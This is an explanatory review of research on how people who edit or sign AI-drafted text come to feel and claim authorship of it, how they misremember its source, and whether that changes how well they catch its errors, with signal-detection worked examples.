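# How taking authorship of AI-drafted text affects whether people catch its errors

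## What it means to own a draft and to check it

People now use language models to draft emails, reports, medical notes and code that they send under their own names. They usually edit, approve or sign the draft first, and many organisations rely on that step to catch the model's mistakes. Researchers study when people come to treat a model's draft as their own work, and whether doing so makes them better or worse at finding its errors.

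In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a critical "and perhaps final" safeguard against the risks of AI systems. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), similarly says that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself improve outcomes.

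In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks a chatbot to turn a spreadsheet into a one-page sales summary. She rewrites the opening, cuts a paragraph, softens a remark about a competitor and sends the page to her manager under her own name. She has read the sentence about growth in the northern region twice without noticing that it gives the figure as 14 per cent instead of the 4 per cent in the spreadsheet.

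### Four senses in which the page is hers

The analyst may feel that the draft is hers. Psychologists call this psychological ownership, which *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes as coming to experience a thing as an extension of oneself. The feeling seems to depend on the work a person puts in. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that did not. People felt little ownership when they had merely approved suggestions, but they kept a sense of ownership when they had led, iterated or rewritten, sometimes on tasks they could not have completed without AI. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a writing assistant for online mental health support, several participants who edited text supplied by the system called themselves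 proofreaders, not authors. By these accounts, the analyst is a borderline case. The accounts describe how the work felt and don't show how well anyone checked it.

Her name is also on the page, which is declared authorship. Declared authorship can differ from a sense of ownership. In what researchers call the AI ghostwriter effect, people do not feel they own AI-written text, yet do not name the AI as its author.

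Source memory is memory of where a sentence came from, rather than what it said. If someone asks the analyst next month who wrote the line about the northern region, she may well say that she did. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that source memory was weakest for work that mixed human and AI contributions.

Finally, she may accept responsibility, which means she must answer for the 14. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for testing how well people work with AI, holds the sender responsible for a piece of work however it was produced. Someone can be responsible in this way without feeling any ownership. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) gives peer review as a setting where people have responsibility without ownership. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) cites a study of 30 people in which participants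 felt that code was less theirs when AI contributed more to it, but their willingness to answer for the running system stayed comparatively steady.

Questionnaires do not always separate attachment from responsibility. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) measures psychological ownership by averaging four ratings: personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. Someone who feels responsible for a text but not attached to it can therefore get the same middling score as someone who feels attached but not responsible. This is a problem because attachment and responsibility may well have opposite effects on checking.

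A person who rewrote every paragraph of a draft has good reason to feel that the text is theirs. People over-attribute authorship to themselves when they feel, claim or remember a larger share of a text than they contributed, so showing this requires a record of who did what. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built such records from chat logs. They split each task into small checkable requirements, then traced whether the person or the model had introduced each one and which of them had carried it out. Across 638 logs, people did 75 to 89 per cent of the goal-setting, depending on the kind of task, and models did 96 to 99 per cent of the execution.

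Ten participants in the same project planned a trip with a model and rated their own contribution before and after seeing an analysis of their session. On a five-point scale, their rating of their share of the execution fell by 1.8 points. Their rating of their own goal-setting rose by 0.2 on average, though individual ratings moved about a point up or down. On average, they had overestimated their share of the execution but not their goal-setting. The sample was small, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have anchored on the scores they were shown. The study did not measure whether participants caught errors.

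### Does ownership dull criticism or sharpen it?

Owners may check their drafts less well for several reasons. A writer who knows what a sentence should say tends to read what she meant and skip the words. Once she has approved a version, finding a fault in it also means admitting that she approved a fault. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that even compulsory verification can strengthen a user's attachment to a view that was mistaken from the start, though this is a caution in a design proposal, not a result. In choice blindness experiments, people defend an answer that someone has secretly swapped for their own, which suggests how readily people justify answers they believe they gave. People also tend to overvalue what they consider theirs, so a weak passage may look better to its owner.

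The rival hypothesis is that ownership makes people feel responsible and therefore check more carefully. This is plausible, but the evidence on responsibility is mixed, and most of it comes from studies of decision aids, not drafting. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots trained on computerised cockpits in scenarios where the automation could lead them into errors. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. In analyses run afterwards, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to commit errors. However, careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable, since that feeling was not randomly assigned.

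In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues had 93 participants, most of them students, act as personnel managers and pick five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. In each of two rounds, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Some participants read that the law required them to verify the assessment, that the decision was their responsibility and that they would have to explain it. They checked no more than the control group, but participants who instead read that such systems make errors did check more. However, Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which people responsible for overall performance or accuracy verified more and made better decisions.

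Telling people they are responsible evidently does not always make them feel or act that way. These experiments test only the second half of the argument, that responsibility leads to checking. The pilots and the would-be managers had written nothing, and nobody measured whether they felt the machine's output was theirs.

Automation bias can cause people to miss the same errors even when they feel no sense of authorship. Mosier and colleagues define it by the mistakes people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5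 per cent among very experienced ones. (The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use.) The review also cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

Writing tools can also lead people to accept more text while feeling less ownership of it. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people whose assistant drew on their own reading highlights relied on it more and edited less than a comparison group, yet reported lower ownership (3.72 against 4.80). The study did not count errors. It is also uncertain how well laboratory results apply to work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs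 than when crowdworkers judged matters in which they had no stake.

So the analyst's wrong figure proves little. She may have let it through because the page felt like hers, or because she trusted a chatbot to copy a number correctly. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to keep the text and its stated origin the same and change only how much readers regard the text as their own.

### Measuring what a reviewer catches

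Experimenters usually plant mistakes, known as seeded errors, in the material and see who finds them. For example, in *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an assistant that occasionally offered ungrammatical suggestions. The researchers counted how many of these suggestions each person accepted and asked in a survey how far the letter reflected the writer's own voice. The study is unusual in measuring both ownership and error detection.

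Counting catches is not enough, though. A reviewer who objects to everything catches every error, and as Peh and colleagues put it, a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. So researchers need two rates: the hit rate H, the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound drafts that the reviewer wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people overseeing AI, turns these into two further quantities:

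- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The formulas are based on the idea that every draft gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, which is stronger on average for faulty drafts than for sound ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. The criterion is the strength of impression at which the reviewer starts to object, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A reviewer with a higher criterion wants more evidence before objecting.

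The figures below are invented. A reviewer reads 100 drafts, of which 20 are faulty and 80 are sound.

| The reviewer | Faulty flagged (of 20) | Sound flagged (of 80) | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| treats the drafts as someone else's | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| treats the drafts as their own | 9 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| sees errors less well | 9 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

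When the reviewer treats the drafts as their own, three more faulty drafts go out. The reviewer's ability to tell faulty drafts from sound ones barely changes (1.53 against 1.52), but their criterion shifts, so they need more evidence before objecting. Accuracy alone would hide this shift, since the reviewer gets 84 drafts right in the first row and 85 in the second. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises the same problem with evaluations of AI decision aids that measure only performance and agreement with the AI.

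Whether the higher criterion is a fault depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold, β\*, which is how many times likelier an impression should be to come from a faulty draft than from a sound one before the reviewer objects:

β\* = (share sound ÷ share faulty) × (value of passing a sound draft + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

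With 80 sound drafts to 20 faulty ones, and a missed error doing as much harm as a needless query, the best threshold, β\*, is 4. The reviewer's actual threshold, calculated as e^(d′c), is about 2.2 for other people's drafts and 3.8 for their own, so it is closer to the best threshold when they check their own. If the stakes on faulty drafts are four times as high, as they might easily be with a drug dose, β\* drops to 1 and the reviewer checks their own drafts considerably worse than other people's.

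The reviewer in the last row of the table also catches 9 errors, but needs a different remedy because faulty and sound drafts have come to look more alike to that reviewer. If a manager urges both reviewers to be more suspicious until each catches 12 errors again, the owner with intact sensitivity will wrongly flag about 8 sound drafts, as in the first row. The reviewer who sees errors less well will wrongly flag about 20, and colleagues may soon stop taking the flags seriously. That reviewer needs something that makes errors easier to see, such as the source spreadsheet next to the figure, more time or better training.

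When people have a raised criterion, meaning they are less willing to report an error they suspect, the remedy is to make objecting easier or seem more worthwhile. *Bias in the Loop*, an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, found that people corrected fewer AI errors when they had to enter the correct value as well as flag the error. Dropping that requirement won't help people notice errors, but it may get them to report the ones they do notice.

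The ways ownership might dull criticism should affect sensitivity and the criterion differently. Familiarity should lower sensitivity, because the owner no longer sees the error. Self-justification and overvaluing should raise the criterion, because the owner sees something odd and lets it pass. Responsibility could help by making the owner read more closely or object more readily, and only the false alarms would distinguish the two.

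The counts are often too small to support such fine distinctions. A difference between 12 and 9 catches by one reviewer could easily be chance. When a test contains only a few errors, many people catch all or none of them, which makes z infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual correction, which is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so that three catches out of three become 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. They also advise estimating sensitivity across several tests.

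## Writers who claim AI text they do not feel is theirs

The AI ghostwriter effect gets its name from two experiments by Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), reported in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. Participants produced postcards as if they were visiting New York, by hand or with a language model, and published them on a blog-style website. The researchers fixed in advance how much of each postcard a person could write, so they could compare what people had contributed with how far they felt the text was theirs and whom they named as its author. *Authorship Drift* (2026), which follows writers' confidence and trust as they work with a model, notes that most research on authorship relies instead on people's own ratings of their contribution.

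### Two experiments with postcards

In the first experiment, in July 2022, 30 people each made four postcards. OpenAI's GPT-3 supplied the text for three of them. The four methods, which people used in varying order, gave them different amounts of influence:

- Writing: the person typed 100 to 200 words without AI.
- Editing: the person received a generated postcard and could insert, delete or replace up to 30 words.
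- Choosing: the person picked one of three generated postcards and could not change it.
- Getting: the person received one generated postcard and had no say in its wording.

Draxler and colleagues measured psychological ownership by asking people "To whom should this text belong?" and having them answer on a slider from "me" to "AI". They measured declared authorship by what each person typed into the author field of the website's upload form.

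All three AI methods moved the slider far towards the AI compared with writing by hand (partial η² = 0.67, a very large effect), but they did not differ reliably from one another. People said they had more control when they could change 30 words than when they could change none, yet they did not clearly feel that the postcard was more theirs. When they came to the author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI under any of the three methods. With Getting, 23 people left it out although it had written every word. (One of the 23 gave the author as "random".)

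Seventeen of the 30 thought that nobody should have to label AI-assisted text. One called the AI "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Another thought it was fine not to mention the AI as long as the person reviewed the text before sending it. On this view, reviewing the text is what entitles someone to claim authorship. Others worried that readers might be offended that a friend hadn't made the effort to write.

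Both measures have weaknesses. Participants used the slider to indicate to whom the text *should* belong, and someone might answer "me" because she requested the postcard, whether or not she feels the text is hers. The author field is ambiguous too, since she might enter her own name just because the postcard is written in the first person. On the other hand, Draxler and colleagues point out that nobody received these postcards, and they expect that people with more at stake would credit the AI even less.

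The second experiment, in December 2022, used only the Getting method, with 96 new participants. Each received two AI-generated postcards. The researchers told them that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other. This time participants chose the author or authors from a list that included their own name, "AI", "GPT-3", "Human" and "Sasha".

When shown the list, 71 of the 96 people (74 per cent) credited the AI, compared with at most 23 per cent in the first experiment. The list is the most obvious explanation for the difference, because it showed people that they could name an AI, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The second took place just after the release of ChatGPT, when many more people had heard of such systems. The effect in the larger experiment was much weaker than its name suggests, since only about a quarter of people left out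 an AI that had done all the writing.

People credited Sasha slightly more often than the AI (79 of 96, or 82 per cent). They also felt that the text was slightly more their own when they thought an AI had written it (d = 0.21, about a fifth of a standard deviation). Draxler and colleagues describe the gap in crediting as highly significant, but the statistic they report (χ² = 31.9) does not fit their counts. They say they used a McNemar test, which compares two answers from the same people, but that test cannot give a value above 8 when the two totals differ by only eight people, as theirs do. The gap may be real, but it is less certain than they suggest.

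People's sense of whose text it was only weakly matched whom they named as an author. Those who placed the text nearer the AI's end of the slider were only a little more likely to name the AI (rank correlation 0.24). The correlation was almost the same for Sasha, the ghostwriter (0.26), so the mismatch is not limited to AI. People seem to treat an AI's help much as they treat a ghostwriter's.

Draxler and colleagues expected personalisation to make no difference to ownership, and they found none. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on each person's own writing for half the participants and gave the other half stock postcards. The tuned postcards resembled people's own writing more closely (similarity 0.77 against 0.72), but people felt no more ownership of them. With only 30 participants, this is weak evidence. By the researchers' calculation, the data were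 about 2.4 times as likely if tuning had no effect as if it had one. They had also told *everyone* that the model was personalised, so the result suggests that real tuning adds little when people already believe the text is personalised. It does not show how that belief affects ownership. *AI Personalization Paradox* found that personalisation went with lower ownership, but its assistant drew on people's reading highlights, not their writing style.

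Wasi and colleagues, cited in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, also found that people were willing to claim authorship of content they did not feel they owned. The citing paper itself reports that students felt less ownership of code when they used a model. Wasi and colleagues found that people felt less ownership of generated poems than of generated emails. If that holds generally, studies that use postcards and short stories may exaggerate how little people feel they own the reports and messages they produce at work.

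### What makes a generated text feel like one's own

Draxler and colleagues' participants never told the model what to write. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, let people write the prompt and varied its required length. In their first experiment, 31 people produced stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Each person wrote one story alone and prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old, for three others. They then rated their ownership from 1 to 7 on the same four-part measure as *Who Owns the Text?*.

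| What the person wrote | Minutes spent | Mental demand (1–7) | Similarity of prompt to story (0–1) | Ownership (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt of at least 3 words | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 8.4 | 3.9 | 0.59 | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 9.5 | 4.1 | 1.00 | 6.29 |

Lengthening the prompt from a few words to a paragraph added 2.1 points of ownership, and doubling or tripling the paragraph added only 0.7 more. In a second experiment with 34 other people, Joshi and Vogel increased the prompt length to as much as 250 words, longer than the story it produced. Ownership stayed between 4.5 and 4.7, compared with 6.19 for stories people wrote alone.

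Effort and ownership rose together in the first experiment, but the bottom two rows of the table are evidence against effort as the whole explanation. People who wrote the longest prompts spent about as long as people writing alone, and the two groups' ratings of mental demand and effort did not differ reliably, yet the prompt writers still felt 1.7 points less ownership. The main remaining difference is that the model had replaced their sentences with its own. Joshi and Vogel suggest that ownership levelled off because, beyond 150 words, longer prompts no longer brought the story closer to what the person had typed. They add that ownership might keep rising with prompt length if models followed prompts more faithfully.

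Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, also doubt that effort explains everything. In three experiments with 651 people in total, AI-assisted creative work felt less authentic to its makers and less connected to who they were. They also thought it contained less of their love, which statistically accounted for much of the difference in authenticity, even after the researchers controlled for how much effort people thought the work had taken.

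Findings from office writing are milder. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment that Lee and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. They assigned about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management to do a writing task like their usual work without AI, by developing their own ideas with an AI, or by copying and pasting its answers. Compared with writing without AI, copying lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20 per cent, and their confidence in their own ability and sense that the work was meaningful by nearly 10 per cent each. Collaborating with the AI made no meaningful difference to any of these.

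By the same calculation, Joshi and Vogel's storytellers lost 71 per cent of their ownership when they wrote only a three-word prompt. The two figures come from different questionnaires, so the comparison is rough, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. Stories are more personal than office documents. Joshi and Vogel's participants also tried every condition, in random order, so many of them had already written a longer prompt or a whole story when they rated the three-word one. Lee and colleagues' participants did the first task in only one way, so they had no such contrast.

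Other experiments found similar effects on ownership. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use reduced both ownership and the sense of meaning at work among 408 participants, though people who were satisfied with their jobs felt the loss less. In a problem-solving experiment, *Support Or Substitution* (Freise and Moritz, 2026) found that ChatGPT improved people's performance but lowered their ownership of the result. *Between the Spark and the System*, an experiment with 400 people, found that participants felt more ownership of creative work when the AI supported them than when it automated the task.

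It is less clear how much involvement people need to feel that a text is theirs. Changing 30 words of a finished postcard gave people little more sense of ownership, while developing their own ideas with a model preserved it. Similarly, students interviewed for *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* felt that work was theirs when they had set its goals, evaluated the output, revised it in their own voice and could explain the final version. When people get involved may therefore matter as much as how much they do, because someone who sets the direction and then questions the result makes decisions that are closed to someone who only edits a finished draft.

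According to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026), Baldeo and colleagues at Middlesex University surveyed 1,923 people in Canada and the United States and found that those who challenged a chatbot's output or added their own research reported more ownership than those who took it at face value. This is a correlation, and checking could easily be the cause of the ownership, since people who question and correct a draft may feel it is theirs because of the work they put in. Researchers who find that owners check more carefully will need to rule this out. Similarly, when an interface raises ownership by making people write more, any improvement in checking might come from the extra thought rather than the feeling of ownership.

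### When ownership falls, felt responsibility falls too

Joshi and Vogel folded responsibility into their measure of ownership. Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, treated the two separately and asked whether one depends on the other. They had 138 people complete a writing task by hand or with an assistant based on GPT. The assistant lowered four things that psychologists regard as sources of ownership:

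- control over the text
- investment of oneself in it
- knowledge of what it contains
- the fit between the text and one's idea of oneself

Ownership fell as a result. So did felt responsibility, and Rose and colleagues report that ownership "fully mediates" this loss.

Mediation analysis splits the effect of the assistant on responsibility into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

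Here a is the change in ownership that the assistant causes, and b is the difference in responsibility that goes with each point of ownership among people who worked in the same way. If the assistant lowered ownership by 2 points and each point went with half a point of responsibility, the route through ownership would account for a 1-point loss of responsibility. Mediation is "full" when that route accounts for the loss and the remaining direct effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

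On this account, people feel less answerable for an AI-assisted text because it feels less like theirs. The experiment supports only part of that. The researchers assigned people to use the assistant, so its effect on ownership is causal. The link between ownership and answerability is only a correlation, because the researchers could not assign anyone a level of ownership. A conscientious person might rate both highly, or might feel that a text is hers because she expects to answer for it. The assistant may also have a direct effect on answerability, one that doesn't run through ownership, that was too small to detect. If the two groups were equal in size, an experiment with 138 people would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

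The result also seems to conflict with the small coding study that Camargo cites, in which participants felt less ownership but stayed about as willing to answer for the running system. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. A person can feel little responsibility for how a text came out and still accept that she will have to fix it if it goes wrong. Willingness to answer for the outcome may matter more for catching errors, but nobody in either study had to look for mistakes.

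Writers' reduced knowledge of the text could make them better or worse at checking it. Familiarity can hide errors, so a less familiar draft might be easier to proofread. But a writer who doesn't know why a figure is there or where it came from may have nothing to check it against.

### The IKEA effect

People tend to overvalue things they have helped to make, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. Norton, Mochon and Ariely demonstrated it in 2012 by having people assemble IKEA boxes, fold origami or build LEGO sets. According to Learning Loop's summary, *IKEA effect*, participants would pay significantly more for an item they had assembled than for an identical ready-made one.

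The effect disappears when people take apart what they have built, so time spent is not enough to produce it, according to an encyclopedia entry also titled *IKEA effect*. The entry lists competing explanations: pride in finishing the job, attention to the object's good points, a link between the object and the maker's self-image, and psychological ownership. If attention to good points is the cause, an author may overlook a weak passage in a draft, whereas if pride is the cause, the author may see the weakness and still think the draft good enough.

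In *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024) tested whether effort still makes people value a product more when a machine does most of the making. In an online experiment, 174 people in Germany created images with generative AI. They valued the images more when they had put more effort into the collaboration, which suggests that people can become fond of something without making it by hand.

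Someone who steers an image through several rounds and then rates it highly isn't necessarily overvaluing it, because the result may really suit him better. The 2012 study rules out this explanation because its assemblers were comparing identical goods. A study of generated work could address it by also getting a rating from someone who had no part in making the image or text. Images also differ from reports in that liking one's own picture does no harm, whereas someone who likes his own sales summary may leave a wrong figure in it.

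If the IKEA effect carries over to text, it should be strongest in people who rewrite and argue with the model, which would put them at most risk of judging a draft too leniently. It should be weakest in people who paste, but they may be lenient for other reasons. In Lee and colleagues' study, the people who copied text felt the least ownership, yet they reported more enjoyment and more satisfaction with the result than people who had written by hand, with gains of up to 29 per cent. They had little effort to justify, so they may simply have thought the text was good or been glad to have it done.

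### Large claims and small feelings

Writers who use AI drafts often claim more authorship than they feel. Draxler and colleagues' participants who published a generated postcard under their own names had changed at most 30 words of it, and in the Choosing and Getting conditions they had changed none. Yet participants as a group placed the generated postcards nearer the AI's end of the slider, so they were not mistaken about who had written them. People can also feel more authorship than is warranted, as did ten trip planners in Kim and colleagues' project who overestimated how much of the work they had done. But most of the experiments here found that AI drafting reduces the feeling of authorship.

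People seem to decide whether to claim AI text partly by considering how readers will react. One of the five writers in *TombWriter* (2026), a study of a tool for writing stories with AI, hesitated to claim a passage as their own "because it is so obvious" that a machine had written it, and expected others to point this out. A model whose prose passes for human would remove that reason to hesitate. Even so, some people feel uneasy about claiming AI text. Carson and colleagues cite work by Hass and colleagues in which people felt guiltier about emotionally meaningful messages when AI had written them, because passing the words off as their own seemed dishonest.

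This complicates the idea that ownership makes people miss errors. None of these experiments counted missed errors, so we can only infer what their results mean for checking. Draxler and colleagues came closest by asking people whether they had "revised this postcard critically", but they planted no mistakes.

Familiarity, self-justification and overvaluing should all depend mainly on feeling that a text is one's own, or on the work of producing it. A person who pastes a generated report and signs it has little of either, so attachment is unlikely to explain why she misses a wrong figure. She may have trusted the model or, if Rose and colleagues are right, she may not have felt responsible for the report. In that case, making her feel more ownership could help. But it could make errors harder to catch for a colleague who spent the afternoon reworking the same report, because he already has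 work to defend. A study that measures ownership by the name on a document will therefore mix people who miss errors for different reasons.

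## Forgetting which parts the AI wrote

Participants in Draxler and colleagues' study named the author of a postcard soon after making it, so those who left out the AI had presumably not forgotten its role. Someone who returns to a report a week later may honestly believe that she wrote a passage the model supplied. She then unintentionally claims too much authorship because her source memory has failed.

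*The AI Memory Gap* reports an experiment by Zindulka, Goller and colleagues on how often people forget which parts the AI wrote. The researchers preregistered it, recording their plan before they collected the data. They measured what participants remembered, but not how much the text felt like their own or whether they caught errors in it.

### A week between writing and remembering

The 184 participants, all from the United States or Britain, each worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. They entered five ideas for each problem, each in one to three keywords, and then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. This is a two-by-two design, because the idea and the sentence could each come from the person or the AI. Everyone worked in all four ways (a within-subjects design),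 so the researchers could compare the same person's memory across them.

Participants could only paste the chatbot's words and delete some of them when it was switched on, and could not paste at all when it was off. This gave the researchers an unusually clear record of who wrote what, but it meant that nobody reworded the AI's sentences the way people do at work. When the chatbot was on, participants who already had an idea also had to get it from the chatbot, so some of the "AI" ideas may have been their own.

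About a week later, participants saw 60 sentences, each shown with the problem it addressed. They had produced 40 of the sentences in the first session and had never seen the other 20, which were distractors. Twelve distractors addressed problems the person had not worked on. The other eight addressed familiar problems but contained a proper name, such as the name of an invented product, so that they wouldn't resemble anything the person had produced. For each sentence, participants said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, answered the same question about the sentence, and rated how sure they were.

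The distractors serve the same purpose as the sound drafts in a test of reviewers. Participants recognised 87 per cent of their own solutions, but also claimed to remember 27 per cent of the distractors.

| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
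| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report these results as changes in odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Suppose a participant recognises 13 solutions that she produced alone and is right about where 12 of the ideas came from. Her odds are 12 to 1. For 13 solutions in which the idea came from the AI and she wrote the sentence, she gets 5 right and 8 wrong, so her odds are about 0.6. That is 95 per cent lower than 12, which is the drop the researchers report, but her right answers have fallen by less than 60 per cent, from 12 to 5. When the idea was hers and the AI wrote the sentence, she gets 8 right and 5 wrong, and the reported drop in odds is 86 per cent.

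People were better at remembering who had written the sentence. Their odds of being right were 65 per cent lower when the AI supplied only the idea, and 63 per cent lower when it supplied only the sentence, than when they worked alone. Accuracy fell from 91.5 per cent to about 80 per cent.

Mixing human and AI work reduced people's accuracy more than using AI throughout. When the AI did both jobs, people correctly remembered the source of 79 per cent of the ideas. They would have been right about fewer than one in ten if the two drops in accuracy for ideas had simply combined.

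### Which way the mistakes went

Only some of these mistakes are over-attribution, since crediting the AI with one's own idea also counts as a mistake. Participants had only two answers to choose from, so the accuracy figures also show how often they erred in each direction.

| What people judged | AI's work remembered as their own | Their own work remembered as the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Idea, when the same source wrote the sentence | 20.7% | 7.6% |
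| Idea, when the other source wrote the sentence | 62.3% | 36.0% |
| Sentence, when the same source had the idea | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Sentence, when the other source had the idea | 20.0% | 21.0% |

Averaged over the two ways of working, people claimed roughly 42 per cent of the AI's ideas as their own and credited the AI with 22 per cent of theirs. For sentences, both error rates were about 15 per cent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people take too much credit for ideas, but it does not show the same bias for wording.

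Some of the right answers will have been lucky guesses. To separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each answer as the end of a path through several uncertain steps. A person recognises a solution with probability d. If she recognises it, she remembers its source with probability s. If she doesn't remember the source, she guesses "AI" with probability β and "myself" otherwise. A further probability, f, covers distractors that she wrongly claims to remember. For a solution she recognises, this gives:

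- chance of claiming the AI's work = (1 − s) × (1 − β)
- chance of giving away her own work = (1 − s) × β

People remembered the source of only about two in five of the ideas they recognised (s = 0.39), and when they had to guess, they leaned towards themselves (β = 0.43). At these rates, a writer would claim 35 per cent of the AI's ideas and credit the AI with 26 per cent of her own. For sentences, people remembered the source more often (s = 0.62) and leaned towards the AI when guessing (β = 0.60), so she would claim 15 per cent of the AI's sentences and credit it with 23 per cent of her own.

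The model averages over all four ways of working, so it cannot explain why the mixed ones had the worst results. It also uses the same β for the distractors, which would have raised β if those sentences struck people as machine-written. That may be why the model predicts that people attribute more of their own sentences to the AI than the table shows.

### How people work out where a thought came from

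Participants correctly identified the source of AI ideas that they had written up themselves only 38 per cent of the time. Guessing at random would have been right half the time, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, and something must have biased them towards the wrong answer.

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the standard account of such errors, the source monitoring framework, in *Source Monitoring*. The framework's main claim, as *Monitoring what is real* summarises it, is that memories carry no label for their source, so people infer the source from what the memory is like. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will conclude that she heard it on the radio. Memories of one's own thoughts tend to contain more traces of mental work and less sensory detail than memories of things seen or heard. People also rely on plausibility. *Source memory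 for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides she must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics.

This fits the mixed cases well. At the test, participants saw the sentences but not the original keywords. A participant looking at a sentence she had composed would recognise her own phrasing and perhaps remember the effort of finding it. She took the effort she had put into the sentence as evidence that the idea was hers too. When the chatbot had phrased her idea, the unfamiliar wording made the idea seem like someone else's. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes a similar two-way confusion with physical actions, in which people remember doing things they only watched and watching things they did.

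Huang and Shanks (2021) note in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* that source memory also suffers when the possible sources are alike. People should therefore find it hard to remember which parts of a lightly edited AI draft the AI wrote. Most of the participants (58 per cent) said that tone, grammar, length or British versus American usage had helped them decide who wrote what, and a few minutes of editing can remove all of these cues. Editing also leaves the person with a real memory of working on the passage. This is an extrapolation, because participants in the experiment could only cut words from the AI's sentences.

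When participants in a study by Zindulka and colleagues had forgotten who wrote a sentence, they tended to guess the AI. The researchers had expected smooth AI prose to give people a strong false sense of having written it, since earlier research found that people took the ease of processing something as a sign that they had produced it. They suggest that people now associate fluent, complete sentences with a chatbot. If so, confident writers may still take smooth prose for their own, while people who find writing hard may attribute it to the AI.

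### Unconscious borrowing from other people

People mistook one another's ideas for their own long before chatbots. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), students in groups of four took turns suggesting new uses for objects such as a brick or a paper clip. They then wrote three ways to improve some of the group's ideas, pictured other ideas, and did nothing further with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall only the ideas they themselves had suggested.

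On average, students wrongly claimed as their own 1.4 of the 12 ideas by others that they had improved in a given way, compared with 0.3 of the 12 left alone. In a second experiment, about improving student life, the figures were 1.6 and 0.6. Picturing an idea made no reliable difference. These rates are far below the 62 per cent for AI ideas that people wrote up, but the tests were very different. The students had to recall ideas unaided and were told not to guess, whereas Zindulka and colleagues' participants had to pick one of two answers for every sentence they recognised.

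Perfect and Stark tested whether students claimed improved ideas as their own because they had adapted them to their own lives. They asked students to improve some ideas to suit themselves and others to suit an older adult. Students claimed both kinds equally often. Thinking up improvements seems to cause the confusion, whether or not the result means anything to the person. People may therefore misremember an AI's idea as their own without feeling attached to it, which is a reason to distinguish source memory from psychological ownership.

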